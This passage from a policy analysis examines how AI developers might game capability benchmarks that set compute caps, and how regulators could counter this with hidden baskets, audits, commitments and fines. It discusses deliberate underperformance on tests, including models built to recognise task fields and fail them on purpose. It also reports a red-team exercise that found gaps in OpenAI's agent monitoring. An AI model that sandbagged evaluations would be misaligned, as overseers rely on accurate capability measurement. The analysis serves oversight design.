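Most of the evidence against carmakers concerns the gap between the values measured in tests and the values they declared. A regulator that ran the task basket itself would not have to rely on a developer's declared score. A car set up to burn extra fuel is a closer parallel to a model that underperforms on a test, but the evidence for this was weaker. Transport & Environment's early data, from 24 versions of five models, suggested that new-test readings were 36% higher than old-test readings. For the whole fleet in 2020, the difference was only 21%, even when calculated from declared values. The sample may have been unusual, or the 2018 rules may have stopped some of the manipulation.

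Outsiders could also check emissions against physical quantities. A driver knows how much petrol went into the tank, and a chemist can weigh HFC-23. A model's general ability has no physical unit, so an outsider who doubts a basket score has to compare it with other tests, which the developer may also have influenced. Anyone can buy a car and drive it, but a developer may never release its best model.

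AI developers should be less likely to game their results than HFC-23 plants or carmakers were, because a bad result usually costs them more. Producing extra HFC-23 cost a plant little, since the gas was waste and cheap to destroy. A carmaker could inflate a declared figure without changing the car. A developer that actually weakens its model usually loses something it could sell.

But a small distortion gains an AI developer much more than it gains a carmaker. A carmaker that overstates its emissions by 4.8% gets a target that is 4.8% looser. If a model's true basket score is 60 and the developer lowers the measured score by 4.8%, the score drops by 2.9 points. On the reference curve from the earlier examples (b = 10), this raises the cap by a factor of 1.9.

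## Hidden and rotating baskets

European carmakers and HFC-23 plants knew which figures would count before they produced them. A regulator could deny AI developers that knowledge by keeping the basket's tasks secret, by replacing them on a schedule, or by publishing a large pool of tasks and drawing the ones that count at random. All three methods make it harder for a developer to get a low score. They also tend to make the score less precise, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check.

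### What the developer no longer knows

A developer gaming the index gives up least if its model fails the basket's tasks and does well at everything else. With a hidden basket, the developer knows only what kinds of task to expect, so it would have to weaken the model on all tasks of those kinds, including some that customers pay for.

Hidden tasks can leak, because people have to write them and the model has to receive them. Rotating the basket limits the damage. If the regulator replaces a quarter of the tasks each year, a developer that has learned all of today's tasks will know three quarters of next year's basket, but none of the basket four years from now.

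A random draw conceals only which of the published tasks will count. Suppose the pool has 10,000 tasks and the regulator draws 100. A developer that knew the draw could lower its score three points by making its model fail five tasks on which it would normally score 60. Without that knowledge, it would have to make the model fail 500 tasks across the pool for the same expected reduction. If the tasks vary widely, it could hardly do this without the model losing real ability.

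If the pool is published, a model might recognise the exact tasks and fail only those. The regulator can make this harder by changing the details of each task after drawing it. The advantage of a published pool is that anyone can inspect it for mistakes, which is impossible with a hidden basket.

### When uncertainty discourages gaming

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service should not know which part of their subject the examiners would test, so that they would have to learn all of it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when this kind of argument holds.

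In their model, an agent divides effort between two tasks and finds one of them slightly easier, but only the agent knows which. The employer wants both done. If pay rises linearly with performance and the agent knows the rates, no set of contracts gets both kinds of agent to work on both tasks. The employer can do better by tossing a coin. In a simple version, only one task earns money, and the agent learns which one after doing the work. An agent who dislikes risk will then put some effort into both. The difference between the two efforts is

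gap = ln(λ) ÷ (r × β)

where λ is how many times more costly the harder task is, r is the agent's dislike of risk and β is the rate of pay. With λ at 1.2 and β at 1, the efforts are:

| Dislike of risk (r) | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

An agent who hardly minds risk does only the easier task, even when a coin toss decides the pay formula. Ederer and colleagues prove that publishing the formula is also better when the employer already knows which task the agent prefers, or doesn't care enough about getting both done. Hiding the formula works best when the agent only slightly prefers one task, or when performance is easy to measure accurately.

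AI developers meet some of these conditions. The regulator wants to measure many abilities, and a developer knows better than the regulator which ones it could give up with little loss. But a large company probably minds risk less than an employee does. Also, a student who doesn't know the exam questions revises the whole syllabus in order to pass, whereas a developer that wants a low score has no such reason to prepare for every task.

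A developer might even like the uncertainty. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the regulator tests a subject in which the developer's model is weak, which would lower its basket score by six points. On the reference curve from the earlier examples (b = 10), the cap either stays the same or quadruples, so on average it grows by a factor of 2.5. A certain loss of three points would only double it. A developer that cared about its average compute would therefore prefer the gamble.

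Secrecy still reduces what a developer can expect to gain from neglecting any one subject. If the developer knows that a subject its customers don't care about makes up 10% of the basket, it can exploit all of that weight. If it knows only that the regulator picked ten of fifty subjects at random, that subject's expected weight is 2%.

### A secret task in a known field

Keeping the tasks secret does not hide the fields they come from. A law or treaty would probably have to say what abilities the index covers, and developers could learn more from each published result. The model whose developer stopped training it to translate rare languages would have scored just as badly on secret translation questions.

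Software can easily recognise the field of an unfamiliar question. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, describes how Anthropic's safety filters affected outside tests of Claude Fable 5. The filters screened every prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. Testers could either accept refusals on flagged questions or have a weaker model answer them. Vals AI, an independent tester, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.2% when the weaker model answered flagged questions and 55.6% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

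Anthropic used these filters openly and for safety, and a regulator could ask for a version without them. But a developer that wanted a low score could build into the model itself the same ability to recognise a field, where it would be less obvious.

Leading models' scores also vary by field, even when no one is trying to conceal anything. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 on the ECI and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the index and 164 on the software engineering version, where Fable scored 167. Epoch AI puts these versions on the same scale as the general index. By the rough conversion used earlier for pretraining loss, the six points between Astra's two results correspond to about four times as much compute. A regulator's choice of fields could therefore matter more than its choice of tasks within them.

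### The cost in precision

A basket of randomly drawn tasks will sometimes be unusually hard or easy for a particular model. The typical size of this error, called the standard error, is

standard error = standard deviation of task scores ÷ √(number of tasks)

If task scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points and the regulator draws 100 tasks, the standard error is 2 points. With b = 10, that error corresponds to a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6, in estimated compute. About one draw in twenty would give an estimate that is off by a factor of 2.5 or more in either direction.

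| Tasks drawn | Standard error, in points | Typical error in estimated compute |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 2.5× |
| 100 | 2 | 1.6× |
| 400 | 1 | 1.3× |
| 1,600 | 0.5 | 1.1× |

Getting the typical error down to 10% would take about 2,300 tasks. The standard deviation may also be higher than 20 points. If the model either passes or fails each task and passes half of them, the standard deviation is 50 points, and a draw of 100 tasks gives a typical error of 3.2×. Repeated attempts would average out luck on each task but not the differences between tasks.

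The regulator can easily reduce the error by giving the same tasks to the new model and the reference models. If it drew a different 100 tasks for each model, the two errors would combine to 2.8 points, or a factor of 1.9. When both models get the same tasks, a hard set lowers both scores. If the two models' task scores have a correlation of 0.8, the error in the difference between them is only 1.3 points, or a factor of about 1.3.

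Drawing a fixed number of tasks from each field also helps. It ensures that no field drops out of the basket by chance, and if half of the variance in scores comes from differences between fields, it cuts the standard error from 2 points to 1.4.

Developers could exploit sampling error through appeals. If a developer can demand a second draw and keep the lower score, its score falls by 1.1 points on average, which raises the cap by about 30% even if the developer has done nothing else to game the index. If the regulator averages the two draws, the developer gains nothing on average and the estimate becomes more accurate.

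### Linking one basket to the next

Statistics offices face a similar problem when they change the shops in a price index. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics keeps the shops in its consumer price sample confidential and replaces them in stages over about four years. It collects prices from the old and new shops in the same period so that a switch to more expensive shops does not look like inflation. Confidentiality helps protect the index from the kind of pressure Argentina's government could have applied once it knew which shops INDEC visited.

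Successive tests also need to share some tasks or models. The ECI uses a method from item response theory, in which scores depend on capability minus difficulty. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so Ho and colleagues fixed their scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. If a regulator replaced every task at once and tested only new models, it could not tell whether the models were better or the tasks were easier.

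Anchor tasks solve this problem by staying in the basket while others change. Suppose a new basket has 20 anchor tasks and 80 new ones. Last year's models averaged 50 on the anchors, and this year's average 60 on the anchors and 40 on the new tasks. The regulator concludes that models have improved by 10 points and that last year's models would have scored about 30 on the new tasks. (This assumes that models improve by the same number of points on every task. Item response theory replaces the assumption with a curve.)

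Now suppose developers lower their scores on the anchors to 55. The regulator sees an improvement of only 5 points and concludes that last year's models would have scored 35 on the new tasks. All 100 tasks now seem to have improved by 5 points, so measured efficiency, M, is too low by a factor of 10^0.5, or 3.2. If the same 20 tasks had counted only as ordinary tasks, losing 5 points on each would have lowered the basket score by one point and M by a factor of just 1.3.

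Anchors are therefore the part of the basket most worth gaming. They are also the part developers are most likely to know, because the regulator has used them before. An error in the anchors carries over to later baskets if each basket links only to the one before it.

Unintentional measurement errors build up in the same way. With 20 anchors and the earlier assumptions about task scores, each link has a standard error of 2.8 points. After four annual links, the typical error is 5.7 points, or a factor of 3.7 in compute.

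A compute regulator can avoid this problem by keeping its reference models unchanged and giving them the new tasks each year. It can then compare new models with the reference models directly, without anchor tasks. Examiners can't do the same because pupils grow up and remember old questions.

This works only while the reference models can do some of the tasks. Benchmark scores near 0% or 100% give little information, so Epoch AI calculates an ECI for a subject only if a model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that subject. Tasks hard enough to test the best new models may be too hard for every reference model. The regulator would then have to train larger reference models or use developers' older models as a bridge between the reference models and the new ones, but developers might have lowered the older models' scores too.

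If it does need anchors, it should keep secret which tasks they are and regularly replace some of them. It should also compare results on old and new tasks of the same kind, and look more closely at any model that does unusually badly on the old ones compared with the reference models.

### Hidden and renewed tests in use

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, uses hidden tasks to test how well AI handles unfamiliar problems that people can solve. Its latest test consists of small games without instructions. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition.

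Testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to its developer's servers. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize requires developers not to keep the tasks but accepts that some may leak over time, so it releases a new version of the test roughly every year. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize refused to run its hidden tasks on Fable 5 when Anthropic insisted on keeping all of the model's prompts for 30 days. A developer under a cap might welcome such a refusal, so a regulator would need the power to set the conditions for testing a model.

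Entrants can also learn a little about hidden tasks from each score they receive. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries to the 2025 competition. A regulator could give each developer far fewer results.

Secrecy did not stop developers from preparing for the earlier tests in the series. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that leading models had been trained, by accident or on purpose, on large numbers of similar tasks. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the test's number codes for colours although the prompt did not mention them. The foundation responded by making the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones. This would also help a compute regulator, because otherwise a developer could lower its score just by stopping its preparation for the test.

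Scores on the new test still rose quickly. At its release, the best score among leading models was 0.5%. About half a year later, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the semi-private games for $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At that price per game, a run of 1,600 games would cost about $760,000, which a regulator could probably afford. Writing the games would be harder, since the foundation set up a small game studio and had ten people try every game.

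The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software for managing the model's memory. A developer under a cap would prefer the setup that gave 62.7%. Hiding the tasks doesn't stop the developer from choosing that setup, so the regulator has to control the software as well.

LiveBench is a rotating benchmark launched in 2024. Its makers regularly add questions based on recent material, such as new mathematics competitions and research papers. Fresh questions do not guarantee a good measure of general ability. Ho and colleagues found that LiveBench scores predicted METR's time horizons worse than guessing the average would have. The same was true of SWE-bench Verified, which has a fixed set of problems, so it is not clear that rotation is the cause.

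The AI Futures Project suggests using something like the ECI, ideally with some private benchmarks as well as public ones, to guide changes to its compute requirements. It separately mentions the option of letting companies use AI for AI research only if the model is below a set ECI score.

Mixing public and private tests makes gaming harder, by an amount that depends on the weights. If private tests made up 30% of the basket and a developer lowered its public scores by five points, the basket score would fall by 3.5 points and the cap would still more than double. But if the reference models did equally well on both parts and the new model did five points worse on the public one, the regulator would have a reason to investigate. This comparison would not catch a developer that neglected a whole field, because its scores would fall on both parts.

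### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows how a test can be secret from the public but not from a developer. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. The mathematicians who wrote its problems had signed confidentiality agreements, and most believed only Epoch AI would use the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

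OpenAI paid for the work on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see most of the solutions. Epoch AI could not reveal OpenAI's involvement without permission, which it received only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with the contributors.

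*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* quotes a statement from Epoch AI that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the problems in training. There seems to be no public evidence that OpenAI broke this promise. But outsiders could not easily check, and a verbal promise would be a very weak safeguard for a basket that determined how much compute a company could use.

Epoch AI also planned a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Withholding the solutions is a sensible precaution against a developer that wants a high score. It would not protect a compute cap, because a developer that wants a low score can answer incorrectly without seeing the solutions. For a cap, the regulator has to keep the questions secret too.

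Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Outside mathematicians might have found many of these errors sooner if the problems had been public.

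If faulty problems lower every model's score in the same proportion, they flatten the reference curve as much as they lower the new model's score, so M does not change on average. M becomes misleading if the regulator corrects the tasks but keeps the old reference scores. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the new version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability. The regulator would mistake at least part of such an increase for better training methods and cut the cap too far, so it has to retest the reference models after every correction.

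FrontierMath has also become too easy for the best models. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom published 68 problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. Models have to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. There is no answer key to leak, but Astra, one of five models tested, solved only 3%, so the test would reveal little about weaker models. The pool also shrinks as people and AI solve the problems, and Epoch AI has since counted 17 solutions.

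### How anyone could contest a secret test

A company that loses half of its permitted compute because of tests it has never seen will want to dispute the result. A government may refuse to join a treaty that works this way. Their objection is reasonable, because secrecy can protect an incompetent or dishonest regulator as well as an honest one. A secret basket would have helped Argentina's government, for example, when it falsified the country's price index.

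Outsiders may be unable to check basic claims about hidden tasks, even when the organisation running the test means well. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, but ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Only people with access to the hidden games can tell which description is right. The difference matters because ARC Prize compares public and semi-private scores to look for signs that developers have prepared for the test.

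The regulator could publish the tasks after using them. Developers could then look for faulty questions and marking errors, and other laboratories could repeat the tests. This is probably the best answer to the objection, but published tasks can't be reused. A regulator that used 400 tasks a year would need 400 good new ones every year. It also couldn't publish its anchor tasks while they were still in use, so the most influential tasks would stay secret longest. If a developer found a serious error, the regulator would already have set the cap, so the rules should allow a quick correction.

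Publication alone does not prove that the regulator chose the tasks before it saw the scores. In the model by Ederer and colleagues, the employer does at least as well choosing the weights after seeing the agent's performance as choosing them by coin toss beforehand. A treaty could hardly give a regulator that freedom, because whoever chose the weights could favour the fields that produced the cap they wanted.

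A cryptographic commitment would prevent this. Before testing, the regulator puts the tasks, weights and marking rules in a file, adds a long random number, runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, and publishes the resulting 64-character string. Nobody can feasibly work out the file from the string or find a different file that gives the same string. When the regulator later releases the file, anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the published string. With a separate string for each task, the regulator can release the old tasks and keep the anchors secret.

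The commitment proves only that the regulator did not change the file. The regulator could still have chosen the tasks badly or shown them to a favoured company. It must publish only one commitment for each round of tests, or it could prepare several baskets and later reveal the one it liked best.

Two governments could jointly draw tasks from a published pool. Each picks a secret number and publishes a commitment to it, and then both reveal their numbers. If the United States picked 7,204 and China picked 5,911, the sum would be 13,115, and the last four digits would select task 3,115. Neither government can steer the result as long as the other picks at random. The government that reveals second could calculate the result first and refuse to continue if it disliked it, so the treaty would need to penalise refusal.

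Rival governments could also write and hold a hidden pool jointly, each contributing half of the tasks, so that neither had to trust a basket written entirely by the other. But each would know its own half and could pass it to its developers. To lower their overall score by three points, American developers with the American half would have to score six points worse on that half. With 100 tasks in each half, and the same assumptions about task scores as before, chance would typically produce a gap of only about 1.8 points compared with the reference models, so a gap of six points would be strong evidence that something was wrong.

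The comparison fails if both governments leak their halves, which they might do if both wanted a looser cap. The treaty could give a third share of the pool to countries without leading AI developers. These countries would gain little from a looser cap and would share the danger if the cap failed.

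## Audits, outside estimates and penalties

Keeping the tasks secret makes it harder for a developer to arrange a low score. A regulator can also look for evidence that does not depend on the tasks. A developer gains from gaming an index only if the regulator cannot tell that its score is too low, and developers hold a lot of information that could reveal this.

### What developers know about their own efficiency

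Developers have to measure their own efficiency gains to decide which new methods to use in an expensive training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses how they do it and gives an example with made-up numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It then works out that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. The efficiency gain is 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3.

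The regulator does almost the same calculation to get measured efficiency, M. If the company's own figure is 3.3 and the basket shows a gain of only 1.5 for the same two models, then either the basket doesn't test some abilities that the company values or the company has lowered the score. An auditor who saw both figures would know to investigate which explanation is correct.

Training records could help answer that question. They show what data the company used, which designs it tried before choosing one, and what reasons its staff gave at the time. They also include checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. If a late checkpoint did much better on the basket's tasks than the finished model, the auditor would want to know what happened in between.

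Records are useful only if they describe the training that took place. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that seven would station inspectors on site and three would have inspectors rerun declared workloads. An inspector who repeats a short stretch of training and compares the result with the next checkpoint could catch a company that lied about its data, but could not tell from the rerun why the company chose that data.

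A company might also change its internal figures once auditors began to read them. It could keep a second set, or choose whichever valid calculation gave the lower gain. Davidson describes an alternative calculation, in which the company trains a model using the 2026 methods but only the previous year's 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5 instead of 3.3. Both figures are correct, because many methods help more in larger runs, but using the lower one would raise the cap by a third. The regulator should therefore fix the scale of the comparison in advance.

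### Bringing out hidden ability

Elicitation is the work an evaluator does to get a model's best performance. The evaluator can give the model better software tools, more time and more attempts, or train it briefly on practice tasks. For an efficiency index, the evaluator should do the same for the reference models, because helping only the new model would make M too high.

Suppose practice raises a reference model's basket score by two points and the new model's by nine. The new model may have been hiding its ability, or its developer may have stopped preparing it for tests of this kind. Either way, the scores after practice are a better basis for M. On the reference curve from the earlier examples (b = 10), the seven-point difference changes M by a factor of five.

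The *Deep Ignorance* experiments showed that fine-tuning can't quickly teach a model knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. An evaluator would therefore need the training records to find deliberate gaps in knowledge.

An evaluator who sees only the finished product may also miss the most capable model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught some recent safety incidents, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

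Jared Kaplan of Anthropic made a similar proposal in the dispute over pretraining loss. According to 机器之心, he wants these embedded evaluators to test unreleased models directly, since these are the most likely to speed up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit such evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested that a company wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI capabilities research. Evaluators could use that pause for elicitation.

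### What METR could establish at Anthropic

The best evidence on what outsiders can learn comes from METR, the nonprofit known for its time-horizon estimates. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not otherwise pay it.

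METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Basis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1× to 2.9× |
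| Models from all developers | 1.4× |

This range would be too wide for a formula that set a cap. Suppose efficiency used to grow by 3× a year, and its growth sped up by the same factor as the scores. At 1.1 times the old speed, it would grow by about 3.3× a year (3^1.1), and at 2.9 times, by about 24× (3^2.9). After one year, caps based on the two estimates would differ by a factor of about seven.

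METR also could not determine why the figure for all developers was lower than the one for Anthropic. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A regulator that suspected gaming would need to answer much the same question, which METR could not answer in eleven weeks inside a cooperative company.

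The public saw much less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, which an efficiency index needs. An outside assessor can evidently get access to such estimates, but other companies and governments could not check how METR interpreted them.

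Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things too commercially sensitive to publish. A regulator could keep this information confidential and still use it, as tax authorities do with company accounts. But a cap based entirely on secret figures would be hard to defend to a rival state.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR also did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Halfway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, a worry that an inspector with legal powers would not have.

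### Errors and judgement calls

Audits are good at finding plain mistakes. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about risk. It agreed with the report that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

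In the public version of its next report, released in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

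The public and private versions left different impressions, though nobody needed to falsify anything. A formula is less sensitive to this kind of wording. With cap = K ÷ M, changing M from 1.97 to 2 lowers the cap by only 1.5%, so a developer gains little by arguing over which side of a threshold it is on.

### What outsiders found at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on 21 July 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. METR's account, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), adds that the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs when testing began.

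The exercise looked for flaws in monitoring and did not measure capability. It is still encouraging that two outside researchers could find serious gaps in three weeks. The exercise also suggests that an auditor who relies on a company's logs should first find out what they omit. A developer could change a model's score on particular tasks during reinforcement learning.

OpenAI agreed terms for a wider set of assessments in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside the company for four months, with access limited to agreed areas. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.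 If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but thinks they fall short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. The rule about conversations would matter a lot under a cap, because employees may be the only people who know why a model does badly on some tasks.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter signed by more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations, sets out what would make such evaluations credible. It asks for access equal to that of highly privileged employees, redactions that are narrow and limited in time, and protection from retaliation, including funding that continues when evaluators reach unflattering conclusions. These conditions would suit an efficiency audit well. But Anthropic and OpenAI invited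 their evaluators, so the existing reviews do not show how well auditors would do against a company determined to mislead them.

### Estimates that developers do not control

Economists could use prices from supermarket websites to check Argentina's inflation figures without the government's help. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably a model with downloadable weights. Anyone can test it for as long as they like, and its maker cannot change its behaviour for the regulator. If the maker is also outside the cap, it has the usual reasons to want a high score.

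If such a model matched a reference model that took ten times as much compute, while the official M was 4, that would be strong evidence that M is too low. This assumes the model's maker reported its compute honestly and did not use distillation, which makes methods look more efficient than they are. But if open models are eight months behind the frontier and efficiency grows by 3× a year, they understate the frontier's efficiency by a factor of about two.

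Prices are easier to observe but harder to interpret. If the price of running a model of a given ability falls tenfold in a year, perhaps chips have become 1.5 times cheaper and companies have halved what they charge to win customers. That leaves a 3.3-fold efficiency gain, but only in running models, which can become cheaper without any improvement in training. A price war would make efficiency growth look too fast, and a chip shortage would make it look too slow. A regulator might use prices to detect that something has changed, but should not calculate a cap from them.

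### Why small replications miss large gains

A regulator could also train models itself, using old and new methods, and measure the difference. It would control the whole experiment, but it could probably afford to train only small models and would know only the methods that companies had published or disclosed.

Tests on small models can miss most of the gain in training efficiency. An earlier study put the total gain for language models between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000×. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100× of it, even after adding estimates for innovations they had not tested. They attributed most of the rest to changes whose benefit grows with compute, chiefly the Transformer.

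The reason lies in how quickly each method improves with compute. Suppose that the part of a model's error that training can remove falls in proportion to compute^(−α) with the old method and compute^(−β) with the new one, where β is larger. Let x be the new method's compute, as a multiple of the amount at which the two methods do equally well. The old method then needs x^(β/α) to match it, so

gain = x^(β/α) ÷ x = x^(β/α − 1)

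If β is 1.2 times α, the gain is about 4 when x is a thousand and 16 when x is a million. A regulator that ran its experiment at the smaller scale and applied the result at the larger one would understate the gain by a factor of four.

Combining results from separate experiments can cause the opposite error. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from individual changes, they got 21.7×, but making the changes together gave only 7.9×. The regulator should test complete methods at several scales and measure how the gain changes. One large run close to the cap would be more useful than many small ones, though it would cost as much as a developer's own largest permitted run.

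### Rules that leave less to gain from a low score

A regulator that doubts its measurements could use the upper end of the uncertainty range for M instead of the central estimate. This would give developers a reason to open their records, because better evidence would narrow the range and usually loosen the cap. But current ranges are wide. The Rosetta Stone study by Ho and colleagues gave a central estimate of about 6× a year and an upper end of 50×. If 6× were correct, a cap based on 50× would hold developers to 12% of the intended ceiling after one year.

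Using the best performer's M reduces the number of developers that can move the index, but it also bases the cap on methods that other developers may not have. If the leader's efficiency is 10 and a rival's is 4, the rival can reach only 40% of the ceiling. The rival would have a legitimate complaint and a stronger reason to copy or steal the leader's methods.

The regulator could also set a minimum yearly reduction in the cap, which measurement could raise but not lower. If the cap has to fall by a factor of at least 3 each year, developers gain nothing by pushing measured growth from 3× down to 2×. If real growth is 10× and developers hold measured growth at 2×, the cap is too loose by a factor of 3.3 after a year, compared with 5 without the minimum. Choosing the minimum is difficult because an error in it compounds every year.

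| Rule | Example of an error | Effective compute allowed, as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Upper end of the range | Real efficiency is 6 and the upper end is 50 | 12% |
| Best performer | The top score is 3.1 points too high by chance (b = 10) | 49% |
| Minimum yearly reduction | Efficiency grows 2× a year for four years, but the minimum is 3× | 20% |

The exact wording of a minimum matters too. Suppose efficiency grows by 3× a year and the regulator's estimate of its level is 1.5 times too high one year and 1.5 times too low the next. If the cap falls each year by 3× or by the measured growth, whichever is larger, each high estimate lowers the cap too far and the low estimate that follows does not correct it. After four years the cap is 3.4 times too tight. If the regulator instead compares the total reduction since the base year with its latest estimate of M and uses the larger,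 the cap is never more than 1.5 times too tight.

All of these rules would sometimes forbid training that the ceiling was meant to allow. That would delay useful systems and let developers outside the cap gain ground. A cap that was obviously too tight would also lose political support. The minimum yearly reduction seems the best starting point, because developers would know the smallest cut to expect and could not avoid it by scoring badly. Its size should stay near the lower end of credible growth estimates, so that any further cut depends on the audits and the basket.

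### How large a fine would have to be

Suppose a developer gains G from a low score but keeps it only if nobody finds out. If the probability of detection is p and the fine is F, gaming does not pay when

(1 − p) × G < p × F

With p at 0.2, the left side is 0.8G and the right side is 0.2F, so the fine has to exceed 4G.

| Probability of detection | Fine needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
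| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.25 |

At a detection rate of 20%, a law that limited fines to 4% of a company's annual revenue would therefore deter only gains worth less than 1% of revenue. A looser training cap could easily be worth more than that to a leading developer. The fine also has to be larger if the developer keeps its gain after detection, as it would if it had already trained a better model. The condition then becomes G < pF, so F has to exceed 5G at the same detection rate. Making the company stop using the model would lower the required fine again.

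Wrongful findings also weaken deterrence. If an honest developer faces a 5% chance of the same fine, only the remaining 15 percentage points of risk discourage gaming. The fine must then exceed about 5.3 times the gain (0.8 ÷ 0.15). Better audits strengthen deterrence by catching more gaming and clearing more honest companies.

### Proving why a score was low

A requirement to prove intent lowers p. If auditors notice half of all cases and can prove intent in 40% of those, only 20% of cases end in a fine, and the fine has to be four times the gain. If the regulator could fine a company for every case it noticed, a fine equal to the gain would be about enough, but companies would sometimes be fined for innocent business decisions.

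The regulator could avoid much of this problem by requiring each developer to submit its own efficiency estimates and explain any large gap between them and M. A senior executive would sign the statement. Investigators would then only have to show that the statement was false, which is usually easier than showing why engineers trained a model in a certain way.

Employees are likely to know the reason for a low score. If ten people know about a scheme and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it is 40%. With three people it is 14%. Rewarding whistleblowers and protecting them from dismissal and lawsuits should raise these figures. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include whistleblower protections, and four include interviews or other human intelligence, although the comparison lists these measures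 under finding hidden chips.

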